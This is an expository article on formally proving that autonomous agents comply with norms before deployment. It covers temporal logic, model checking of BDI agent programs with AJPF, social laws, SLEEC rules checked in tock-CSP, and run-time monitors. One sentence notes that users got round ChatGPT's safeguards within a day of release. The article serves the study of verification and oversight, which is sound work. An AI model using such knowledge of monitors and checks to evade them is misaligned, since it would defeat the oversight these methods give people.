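# Proving that an autonomous agent complies with its norms by design, and what such proofs require of its architecture

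## What it means to prove compliance before deployment

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its actions as it operates, without a person approving each one. A warehouse robot that plans its route is an agent, and so is software that changes customer accounts on a company's behalf. An agent's environment is everything it acts on and gets information from, such as corridors, doors, databases, people and other agents. Its decision mechanism is the part that picks the next action, and may consist of hand-written rules, a planning algorithm or a trained neural network.

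A norm is a rule stating what an agent must, must not or may do, often under a condition or by a deadline. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) explain in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* that a system's designers can let agents break norms and then sanction them, or can make violations impossible, for instance by building the norms into the agent's own decision-making. Compliance by design is a form of the second approach in which developers must show, before the agent goes into service, that nothing it can do under stated assumptions will break its norms.

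### Norms as conditions on traces

A running agent produces a trace, the complete sequence of its states and actions. Many agents have no set stopping point, so logicians usually treat a trace as infinite. One agent has many possible traces, because people and machines respond differently each time and chance also affects what happens.

Norms apply to traces because the current state often doesn't settle what the agent may do. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a producer that makes one item at a time for two customers who keep asking for it. A norm that depends only on the current state can forbid serving one customer, who is then never served, or it can forbid nothing, which allows a trace in which the same customer is served every time. A norm that makes the customers take turns solves the problem, but it has to keep track of whose turn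 it is.

Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions. Its simplest statements are true or false at each position of a trace: *permit* (the robot holds a valid permit), *restricted* (it is in the restricted area). A labelling function connects these words to raw sensor readings and actions. Four operators then build statements about time:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the following position.
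- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that.

Take a delivery robot whose customers work in a restricted area. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", a prohibition, a conditional obligation and a deadline look like this:

G (restricted → permit)

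G (loaded → F delivered)

G (loaded → (¬closed U delivered))

Three formulas state the robot's norms: it is never in the restricted area without a permit, it eventually delivers any parcel it carries, and it delivers before the building closes. The third is slightly stricter than the definition of a deadline in Alechina, Dastani and Logan, where a violation occurs only when the deadline arrives with the duty undone. The formula also fails on a trace where the building never closes and the parcel is never delivered.

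Norms for current software agents often require one action to come before another. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists examples such as authenticating a user before changing an account, or running tests before committing code. In temporal logic, the account rule becomes (¬change U authenticated) or G ¬change, where the second half covers traces in which no change ever occurs.

Permissions are harder to fit into a compliance proof. According to one critique, temporal logic yields paradoxes when applied to realistic norms. Its example was a set of privacy rules under which nobody may collect personal data without a court's authorisation, but destroying the data before anyone reads them makes up for the breach, and medical data fall under a stricter ban. Alechina, Dastani and Logan traced the paradox to the critique's translation of "permitted" as "will eventually happen", which has a different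 meaning. They then wrote three ordinary temporal formulas that classify every possible trace as fully compliant, weakly compliant (each breach is repaired) or violating. That seems a sufficient answer for compliance proofs, where a permission mostly works as an exception that narrows a prohibition, as the permit does in the robot's first norm.

### The claim to be proved

With norms N₁ to Nₖ written as formulas, the claim is this:

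*For every environment E that meets the stated assumptions, and for every trace τ of the agent running in E, τ satisfies N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₖ.*

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that a proof needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a trace that shows how the property fails.

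Verifiers usually build a single environment model that includes everything the assumptions allow, rather than checking environments one by one. If a door may be open or shut, the model contains both possibilities. The model can also include behaviour that never actually occurs. A proof of compliance remains valid, since norms that hold with the extra behaviour also hold without it, but the verifier may report violations that could not occur in reality. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

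A proof guarantees compliance only under its assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states this explicitly for AI systems in general, where a verifier certifies that the system meets a specification relative to a model of the world. If a proof that the robot never trespasses assumes that its permit reader works, the proof doesn't cover cases where the reader is broken.

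### A delivery robot with five states

Suppose the robot collects a parcel at the depot, drives to the gate of the restricted area and asks a dispatcher for a permit. Once it has a permit, it enters, hands over the parcel and returns. The dispatcher may keep the robot waiting, and may withdraw a permit any time before the robot is inside. The whole system then has five states.

| State | True in this state | Possible next states |
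|---|---|---|
| Depot | (none of the labels) | Waiting |
| Waiting, at the gate | loaded | Waiting, Cleared |
| Cleared, at the gate | loaded, permit | Inside, Trespassing |
| Inside | restricted, permit, delivered | Depot |
| Trespassing | restricted, delivered | Depot |

Model checking automatically explores all states of such a finite model. To check the prohibition, the checker starts from Depot and follows every transition. It reaches Waiting, then Cleared, then both successors of Cleared. In one of these, Trespassing, *restricted* is true and *permit* is false, so the formula fails and the checker returns the path Depot, Waiting, Cleared, Trespassing. The failure occurs because the dispatcher withdraws the permit after the robot has checked it and started to move, but before the robot crosses the threshold.

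An engineer can fix this by having the cleared robot ask the gate to lock the permit, and enter only after the gate confirms. Cleared now leads either to a new state, Locked, or back to Waiting if the dispatcher withdrew the permit first. Locked leads only to Inside, so no path reaches Trespassing. The checker visits five states and finds no violation. This result covers infinitely many traces, because each one moves only among those five states. It also depends on a new assumption, that the dispatcher cannot withdraw a locked permit.

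A robot that carried its parcel to the gate and stood there forever would also satisfy the prohibition, which is one reason to check the delivery obligation. That check fails, even after the repair. The checker returns a trace that goes from Depot to Waiting and stays there forever, because nothing in the environment model requires the dispatcher to answer. A robot that never collected a parcel would comply with both norms but be useless. If the robot does collect parcels, no program can guarantee delivery without breaking the prohibition. The developers must either assume that the dispatcher eventually grants a permit and leaves it in force long enough for the robot to lock it, or give up the claim that every parcel arrives.

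Real models are far larger, since each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. For formulas of this kind, the standard method takes time proportional to the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula. Checking norms does not require special tools, however. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes a norm language, FL, that uses existing model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV.

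### Why clean test runs are weaker evidence

Suppose the developers had tested the original robot instead, and the dispatcher withdraws a permit at the wrong moment once in 10,000 deliveries. They would then have about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test deliveries without a trespass, and about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000. A fleet making 500 deliveries a day would trespass about once every 20 days. If the test site used a stand-in dispatcher that never withdrew permits, no number of test runs would have exposed the fault.

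In a similar example, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. Even "probably" is generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would pass the test more than a third of the time. They themselves caution that the operating domain may change, since human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the old miles would then be weaker evidence. They also point to ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

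The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, however, that for a function with finitely many inputs, trying all of them is a proof. Model checking relies on much the same fact. Although the robot has infinitely many traces, it has finitely many states, and a program can check them all.

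Run-time monitoring differs from both because it watches the deployed agent and compares the trace so far with the norms. Since that trace is incomplete, a monitor needs three verdicts, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan adopt from research on software monitoring: satisfied if every continuation would satisfy the norm, violated if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. A monitor can report that the robot has violated its prohibition, but only once the robot is already inside. For the obligation to deliver eventually, the verdict is always inconclusive, because an undelivered parcel may still arrive and a later parcel may not. Monitoring does have one advantage over proof, which is that it observes what actually happens and so needs no environment model to detect a trespass. A monitor that can also block an action before it takes effect becomes a norm layer, and such a layer can itself be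 the subject of a proof.

### Social laws

The idea of fixing rules for artificial agents in advance, and proving something about the result, dates to the early 1990s. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) studied how a designer might derive such rules automatically, and *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) treated the subject more fully. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a Stanford project to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could not foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every corner would get little done. A convention such as keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions without requiring programmers to foresee each encounter or robots to negotiate.

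In Shoham and Tennenholtz's case study, robots move on a grid of n by n cells. One traffic law makes them all follow a single winding loop through every cell. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel through the whole grid to reach a neighboring cell. A subtler law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid and gives right of way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. It requires that the robots can see one cell ahead and that there are not too many of them. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law also prevents collisions, and that a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. Within the law, each programmer can plan routes in any way.

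In their general definition, a social law is a set of pairs, each with an action and a condition under which that action is forbidden. A law is *useful* if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the others lawfully do. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so in the worst case the work required by every known method grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Galimullin and Kuijer showed in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* that the problem remains NP-complete when the conditions may also refer to what groups of agents can bring about.

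All of these guarantees assume that agents obey the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended by asking what happens if some agents ignore it, and left the question open. More than thirty years later, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, extended the theory to actions with uncertain outcomes. They can compute what share of the payoff it would get alone each agent keeps under a given law, again assuming that all agents obey. A social-law theorem has the form "if every agent complies, nothing collides", and compliance by design is an attempt to prove, one agent at a time, that the agents do comply.

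### What a prover may have access to

When different people have programmed the robots in a building, someone who wants proof that a robot complies with its norms may not have its code. Four degrees of access are possible.

A prover with access to the agent's program can examine the exact code that will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes this for BDI agents, which are programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker explores the agent's decisions off-line, so the check adds no overhead while the agent is operating. Having the code does not guarantee an answer, since no procedure can determine for every program whether it complies with its norms.

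A prover may instead have a design model, a formal description from which developers write or generate the code. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a robot design whose engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before switching to emergency protocols. The checker returned a trace of this violation during the design stage.

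Sometimes engineers can control only an agent's action interface, the point where its chosen actions pass into the world. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats agents built on language models this way and puts a monitor at that interface.

In an open market, where strangers' agents trade with one another, an outsider may see only the messages an agent sent and the actions it took. The main views on compliance by design differ on how much access to an agent a proof needs, and on whether observed conduct can ever support one.

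## Proofs from the agent's own program

A group of computer scientists that formed around the University of Liverpool, including Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, argues that a proof of compliance should examine the actual code that makes the agent's decisions. This is practical only if engineers build the agent with the proof in mind. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend putting the important choices into a separate component, which they call a rational agent because it has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them.

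In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and can fly it to any destination. The rational agent picks the destination, then acts again only if a fault or other surprise requires a new choice. The physical system has infinitely many states because speeds and positions vary continuously, but the agent's choices are finite. The agent rarely needs an exact reading, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, so another component can turn the reading into a yes-or-no statement such as "thruster broken". A model checker can then try every case. Engineers can analyse the autopilot separately, with the mathematics they already use for control systems.

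The main alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single model that combines the program's discrete steps with the equations of motion. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue that such models scale badly when decisions involve complex reasoning. Verifiers who use them often replace the decision-making with an arbitrary choice among all possible outcomes, and then get false alarms about choices the real program would never make. Dennis and her colleagues instead keep the decision-making in full detail and reduce the physical world to the inputs it can give the program.

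### A plan in a BDI language

The group writes its decision-makers as BDI agents. The agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A programmer supplies a library of plans that connect the three. In Gwendolen, the group's own BDI language, one plan for a car's cruise control looks like this, slightly simplified:

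```
+!at_speed_limit : {B can_accelerate} <- perf(accelerate), wait;
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. Here `+!` means that the agent has acquired a goal, which is to reach the speed limit. The braces contain the guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may use the plan: it must believe that it can accelerate. The body follows the arrow. It tells the control system to accelerate and then has the agent wait a while before it looks again at whether it has reached its goal. The agent works out whether it can accelerate from a rule:

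```
B can_accelerate :- B safe & ~B driver_accelerates & ~B driver_brakes;
```

The sign `~B` means that the agent lacks the belief. So the agent can accelerate if it believes that doing so is safe and has no belief that the driver is using either pedal.

On each pass through its loop, a Gwendolen agent turns new perceptions into beliefs, selects an intention, finds a plan whose trigger and guard match, and carries out the next item in that plan's body. If the guard above fails, a second plan suspends the goal until the car can accelerate. Another plan applies the brakes when the belief `safe` disappears. An engineer can see why the car accelerated from the goal and beliefs that selected the plan.

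### From facts to beliefs

A conventional safety proof aims at G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with a claim about the agent, where B stands for "the agent believes":

G B ¬bad

They paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is a little stricter, since an agent with no belief either way would fit only the paraphrase. Many of the properties they later prove avoid this difficulty by tying an action to a belief, for example that the car accelerates only if it believes it is safe to do so.

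With this change, a verifier only has to work out what the program will do with each thing it may come to believe, not how the physical world will behave, such as what a car will do when it brakes on ice. The change also makes assumptions about the world easier to examine, because they appear as separate statements that anyone can read and dispute. In a conventional check, they are buried in an executable model, where even the people who built the model may overlook them.

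Fisher and colleagues add an argument from responsibility. A robot that knowingly takes a dangerous action poses a different problem from one that is mistaken, and the proof rules out the first kind. They compare this with aircraft certification. A safety case for a piloted aircraft usually assumes that the pilot, given the right information, will try to keep the aircraft safe, because nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions in advance. With a rational agent, the verifier can prove this instead of assuming it. This is the best argument for the approach, and it depends on the decision-maker being a program whose beliefs and goals a checker can read.

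However, the guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, not their effects. The delivery robot that lost its permit on the way through the gate believed it held one whenever it chose to enter, so a proof about its choices would have succeeded even though the robot trespassed. To prove that the robot would not trespass, the verifier would also have had to assume that a permit, once seen, stays valid until the robot is inside. Stating that assumption explicitly makes it easy to see that it is doubtful.

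### How the check proceeds

The method has five steps.

1. Engineers list everything that can enter the agent from outside. If one component translates sensor readings into beliefs, they can read the list off that component's code. For messages, they look at what the other agents' code can send.
2. A model checker runs the agent's program against all combinations of these inputs, in every order, and tests a property of its choices.
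3. The verifier adds assumptions about the environment, such as accurate sensors, and deduces stronger properties from them.
4. If the agent's code changes, the work starts again from the first step. If only the knowledge of the environment improves, the verifier revises the third.
5. For a system of several agents, the verifier checks each one alone and combines the results by deduction.

Dennis, in a later paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, illustrates the second step with a robot that can perceive two things, an obstacle and a path. One plan stops the robot if it believes there is an obstacle, and the other follows the path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that a robot that believes there is an obstacle will try to stop. The checker tries all four combinations of the two perceptions. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the property fails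 when the robot perceives both. According to Dennis, the errors the group finds typically arise because a programmer has not properly specified what should happen when several events coincide.

The group's software for this is the MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe in detail in *Model checking agent programming languages*. Its checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), extends an existing model checker for Java programs. It runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier choice point and take another branch. The test environment delivers perceptions at random, and AJPF treats each random choice as a branch.

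Properties in AJPF combine temporal operators with statements about what an agent believes, intends, has as a goal or has just done. They cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs. To keep the search small, the satellite study described below treated reasoning as instantaneous, so that perceptions changed only when the agent acted. Such a check would miss a fault that occurs only when new perceptions arrive while the agent is reasoning.

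### Search and rescue

The first of three case studies in *Practical Verification* involves a robot that looks for survivors in a collapsed building, which the study represents as a grid of three by three squares. At each point the robot either sees a human or does not, and the checker tries both. AJPF proved this property, in which ∨ means "or":

G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

If the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe it has visited each of the nine squares.

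Neither result proves that the robot will find anyone, so Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays still. An automatic theorem prover deduced from these assumptions and the second property that the robot eventually finds the human. The deduction fails without the third assumption, because the human could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

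They then added a second robot that lifts rubble. AJPF checked separately that the searcher sends a message if it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, on receiving such a message, eventually believes the human is free. If every message arrives, the two results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a verifier proves that each part behaves properly when given proper inputs, then shows that the other parts supply them. The checker therefore never has to explore the two robots' joint states.

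### Satellites in low Earth orbit

The second study used software that engineers had written, without verification in mind, to control satellites flying in formation. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster, and the agent had to switch lines if one ruptured. The engineers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and in a laboratory, where people could push the satellites off course.

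The checks still led the team to add plans for cases that testing had missed. In one, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when it learned that a thruster had just broken. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it. In related work, Fisher and colleagues found that a satellite asked to move while it was recovering from a fuel leak could try to go to two places at once.

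Dennis and colleagues ran the proofs on a laptop, with these results among others:

| Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, if no thruster fails and its plans work | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if the x thruster may break but changing its fuel line repairs it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken, if any of the three may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
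| The lead agent eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line, if all respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The lead agent, once it believes they are in a square, eventually believes they are in a line, if all respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The second row covers only the x thruster because the conditions for the other two thrusters made the problem too large to check in a reasonable time. So "all combinations of inputs" meant all combinations of the inputs the team kept. The team listed those inputs beside each result, so readers can see what the proof leaves out.

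### Adaptive cruise control

The third study shows how to connect a proof about choices with a proof about physics. Other researchers had already proved that cars obeying a particular control rule do not collide. Under this rule, a car following another may speed up only if it could do so for one reaction time, then brake gently, and still stop behind a leader that brakes as hard as possible.

Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that was more complicated than the rule. It pursued the speed limit as a goal, gave way to the driver and, in a second version, followed the UK Highway Code by keeping to the left lane except to overtake. AJPF then proved, with A for "the agent's last action was", that

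G (A accelerate → B safe)

and that the second version changes lane in either direction only if it believes that the move is safe. If the component that calculates `safe` does so correctly, the extra goals and traffic rules do not interfere with the agent's obedience to the verified constraint. The checker even covered cases in which the driver appears to brake and accelerate at the same time. This may look like wasted effort, but a broken sensor could report exactly that.

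### Proofs that combine several tools

Some norms concern time, which AJPF cannot measure. Dennis describes a platoon of vehicles that drive in a line behind a human-driven leader. AJPF proved that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. A second checker, UppAal, which handles clocks and deadlines, proved that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle ahead of the joining point has opened a gap. A theorem by the same group allows verifiers to combine the two results and conclude that no vehicle starts to join before there is space for it. However, UppAal checked a simplified version of the agents, so only AJPF's half of the proof covers the code that would run.

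The group used contracts for a search-and-rescue rover. Each contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and a logical argument derives system-level properties from the contracts. One property is that if no available route is short enough for the remaining battery power, the rover will eventually plan to go to its charger, unless no route leads there. Each module can then have its own kind of proof, with AJPF for the agents and a different formal method for the route planner. However, AJPF did not fully establish the goal-selecting agent's contract, which covers any set of positions, because it had checked the agent only for particular ones.

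### Laws and ethical choices

The satellite and rescue properties are mostly about competence. The group's work on unmanned aircraft deals directly with norms. Fisher and colleagues report proofs that an aircraft's agent follows three of the UK Rules of the Air: turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, make turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without clearance. The third became

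G (B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

They point out that such checks can expose inconsistencies in the rules. Their formalisations of the first two rules contradict each other if an aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is making a navigational turn near an aerodrome. A program can satisfy both rules only if the agent never believes that all these conditions hold at once.

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen for these cases in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The agent normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or those it has tried have failed, it requests new ones from an external planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it may violate. Using its ranking of these concerns, the agent picks the plan whose violations are least serious, comparing the most serious violations first.

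In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and turning left risks damaging the runway lights and the aircraft itself. The agent turns left. AJPF proved four properties for another scenario, in which an intruder aircraft keeps matching the agent's evasive moves. Together they show that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious. Each proof explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

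*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account and states the result as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. The proof does not cover whether the ranking is right or whether the planner has labelled the plans correctly. In the prototype, a stand-in for the planner returned plans the researchers had written for each scenario. The researchers also had to give the agent extra beliefs only so that AJPF could access the ethical information, which they considered undesirable because such additions might affect how the program runs. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies the same kind of checking to a separate "governor" that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and removes the worse ones.

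### A checked agent beside an unchecked controller

The group's recent work places fewer demands on the rest of the robot. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) fitted a small Gwendolen agent to a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot using statistical estimates. The agent's only duty is to stop the robot immediately if it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. The researchers verified the agent's program with AJPF, verified key functions that connect it to the robot with a second tool, and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. They do not claim to have proved anything about sensor processing, message passing between components or the safety of the overall system.

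This is a considerable shift from the original proposal, because the symbolic agent no longer makes the robot's main choices. The main controller could therefore be a neural network, but the proof covers only a single safety rule, not the robot's other decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* keeps the older arrangement, in which a BDI agent makes the executive decisions. It suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check the formulas against the requirements.

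### Speed, architecture and change

Program checking is slow. On an older example with two rubbish-collecting robots, Dennis and colleagues compared AJPF with the model checker Spin, which works on a translated model of the program. Spin explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds. AJPF explored only 23,655 states for the same property but took nine hours, more than a second per state, because each step of the agent involves many low-level Java instructions. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which reviews checkers for agent programs, also describes AJPF as particularly slow.

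An overnight check is acceptable for a safety-critical system. The growth in the number of states is a more serious problem, and it forced the satellite team to leave inputs out. Restricting the environment reduces the number of states to check. In a later cruise-control check that Dennis reports, assuming that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once cut the check from 4,906 states and 32 minutes to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes. Drivers may not behave that way, so the group adds a run-time monitor to watch for violations of these assumptions.

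Another objection is that the method restricts how engineers can build the agent, because it needs a decision-maker with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A single neural network that maps camera images to steering commands has none of these for AJPF to inspect. The group partly answers this objection with the other half of MCAPL, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a set of Java components for building interpreters for BDI languages. It gives beliefs, goals and intentions a common definition, so that one checker can verify programs in many languages. Dennis and colleagues report that interpreters for two existing languages, SAAPL and GOAL, took about one week and about two weeks to write, respectively. They then verified a system in which agents in three languages worked together.

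That reply deals with dependence on a particular language, but the agents must still be BDI agents or something close to them. It also assumes that a language rebuilt on the common layer behaves exactly like the original, which the team did not prove for GOAL. A proof obtained with the new GOAL interpreter therefore applies safely only to agents that run on that interpreter.

The boundary of what is checked determines which parts engineers can change without breaking a proof. They can replace the motors, the route planner or the image classifier, provided that the new part gives the agent the same kinds of input and still satisfies any assumptions the proof makes about it. They must run the check again if they change the agent's plans, inference rules or interpreter. Even a new plan that looks harmless can break a property that held before, because the new plan competes with the existing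 ones, as in the example of the robot with the obstacle and the path.

If programmers release a new version of an agent twice a year, they can reasonably repeat the check each time. An agent that learns new plans while it operates would need a way to check each one before using it. Dennis and colleagues suggest building the verification techniques into the agent's own reasoning, so it could assess whether a new plan violates its safety constraints, but they leave this to future work.

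## Proofs from a design model of the agent

Developers can look for norm violations in an agent's design before they write the program. This approach treats compliance as a relation between a specification of the norms and a specification of the agent's intended behaviour. The proof should therefore be done at the design stage, when mistakes are easy to correct.

The idea comes from research on business processes. Many companies keep models of procedures such as loan approval, showing the steps and their permitted orders. In *The Journey to Business Process Compliance*, Governatori and Sadiq treated compliance with a contract as a relationship between two sets of specifications, one of which describes how the company carries out the process. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) builds on their compliance-by-design method and applies the same comparison to laws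 and codes, with each clause written in a formal language. An analyst might find that a bank's process allows a payment before the identity check, and correct the model before the bank uses it. Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues report in *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance* that most research in the field has concentrated on matching rules to the design and verification of processes in this way. Checking a model does not show that the bank's staff follow it, and a robot's code can likewise depart from its design.

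### Rules with exceptions

A group of computer scientists and lawyers, most of them at the University of York, has taken this approach to robots. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a language for such requirements, which they shorten to SLEEC rules. The language distinguishes events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which are values the robot can look up whenever it needs them. One rule for a firefighting drone reads:

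```
Rule4 when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
      unless personNearby then GoHome
      unless temperature > 35
```

When the drone starts filming, it must sound an alarm as a warning. If someone is nearby, a loud alarm would be antisocial, so the drone must fly home instead. If the temperature is above 35 °C, the rule requires nothing, because there is probably a fire, which matters more than anyone's privacy. Later exceptions override earlier ones. A response can also have a deadline (`within 2 seconds`) and a substitute if the deadline passes (`otherwise GoHome`).

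Lawyers, ethicists and psychologists helped to design this syntax, and they preferred it to "if … then … else" for rules with several exceptions. Such rules can still be misleading. One rule for a robot that helps people dress requires it to call support within a minute of a fall, `unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency`. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain this as requiring the user's assent except in an emergency. But in their semantics, an exception with no response of its own cancels the whole rule, so the printed version requires no call in an emergency, and a checker would pass a robot that left an injured user on the floor without calling support.

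Every prohibition in the language needs a time limit, because an unlimited one would disable the action for good. The language therefore has no direct equivalent of the delivery robot's standing ban on entering a restricted area without a permit. An engineer could forbid entry for ten minutes after each refused permit, but the ban would then lapse. A robot also cannot break a rule that has no deadline merely by putting off its response, because the rule allows any delay.

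### Comparing a rule with a design

To compare rules with designs, the York group translates both into tock-CSP. CSP, short for communicating sequential processes, is a notation for the patterns of events that a system can take part in. The "tock" is a special event that marks the passing of one unit of time, which is one second in the group's tool. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, reads the measures it needs at once, enforces the response and then starts again. The parts of a response translate as follows, where Skip means that the process has finished:

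| Response | Process | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `SoundAlarm` | SoundAlarm → Skip | The alarm may sound at any time |
| `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds` | 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip) | A third tock cannot occur before the alarm |
| The same, `otherwise GoHome` | (SoundAlarm → Skip) ▵₂ (GoHome → Skip) | After two tocks, flying home replaces the alarm |
| `not GoHome within 5 minutes` | Wait(300) | The drone cannot fly home until 300 tocks have passed |

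Engineers write the designs in RoboChart, a notation for drawing a robot's control software as state machines. A RoboChart model also lists the variables, operations and events that the robot's hardware provides to the software. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains that an accompanying program, RoboTool, calculates the formal meaning of the diagrams and runs the model checkers itself. One of these, FDR, checks refinement, which means checking whether every trace of one process is also a trace of another.

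Plain refinement would reject almost any useful robot, because a design contains many events that a given rule never mentions. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore define a looser relation. Let E be the set of events in the rule, and let t ↾ E be the trace t with everything outside E deleted. A design conforms to the rule if

*for every trace t₁ of the design there is a trace t₂ of the rule such that t₁ ↾ E = t₂ ↾ E, and every measure in the rule has the same value in both traces at each of these events.*

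The tocks have to stay in both traces as well, since deadlines would otherwise drop out of the comparison.

This relation leaves open how the robot gets its information. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Radu Calinescu and his co-authors give the example of a rule that applies above a certain temperature. The robot doesn't need a thermometer if it can find out the temperature some other way. Standard notions of conformance can't allow this, because they don't separate what a robot does for its mission from what it does to perceive its surroundings.

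The proof therefore depends less on the agent's architecture than the Liverpool group's program checks do. Those checks need a program with explicit beliefs, whereas a SLEEC check needs only events, measures and times. A BDI program, a planner and a hand-drawn state machine could all be shown to satisfy the same rule if someone can describe their behaviour in tock-CSP.

That description has to be faithful, because the proof doesn't cover any robot behaviour that the model omits. Measures need particular care, because in the language their values are always immediately available. A robot that has to ask a dazed person whether to call for help may wait for the answer, so its engineers must decide where to represent that delay in the model.

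### Checking the rules against one another

If two rules clash, no design can satisfy both in every situation, so the group checks the rules first. The checker runs two rule processes in parallel and synchronises them on every event they share. The rules do not conflict if, after any trace that both allow, some event other than a tock can still happen.

One rule requires the drone to fly home within a minute when its battery is critical and the air is below 25 °C, and another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR returned a trace in which the battery becomes critical, 13 seconds pass, the alarm sounds and another 47 seconds pass. The first rule now requires the drone to fly home, while the second forbids it. Not even a tock can occur, because the deadline has run out. In other conflicts, time can still pass, but the rules together block every other event.

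A rule is redundant if another rule already excludes everything it excludes. For instance, a rule to sound the alarm is redundant if another rule requires sounding it within two seconds in the same circumstances. In *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) combine the conflict, redundancy and conformance checks in one program, SLEEC-TK, and they have used it to process 199 rules. The output of such checks can be hard for a lawyer or an ethicist to read, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to explain it.

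Checking rules in pairs can miss a problem that involves the whole set. A second method translates all the rules into first-order logic and also checks whether they allow unwanted behaviour or prevent behaviour that the robot needs. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports that four people from different disciplines found its tool helpful for understanding and fixing such problems in four case studies. Passing these checks does not show that a rule set is complete.

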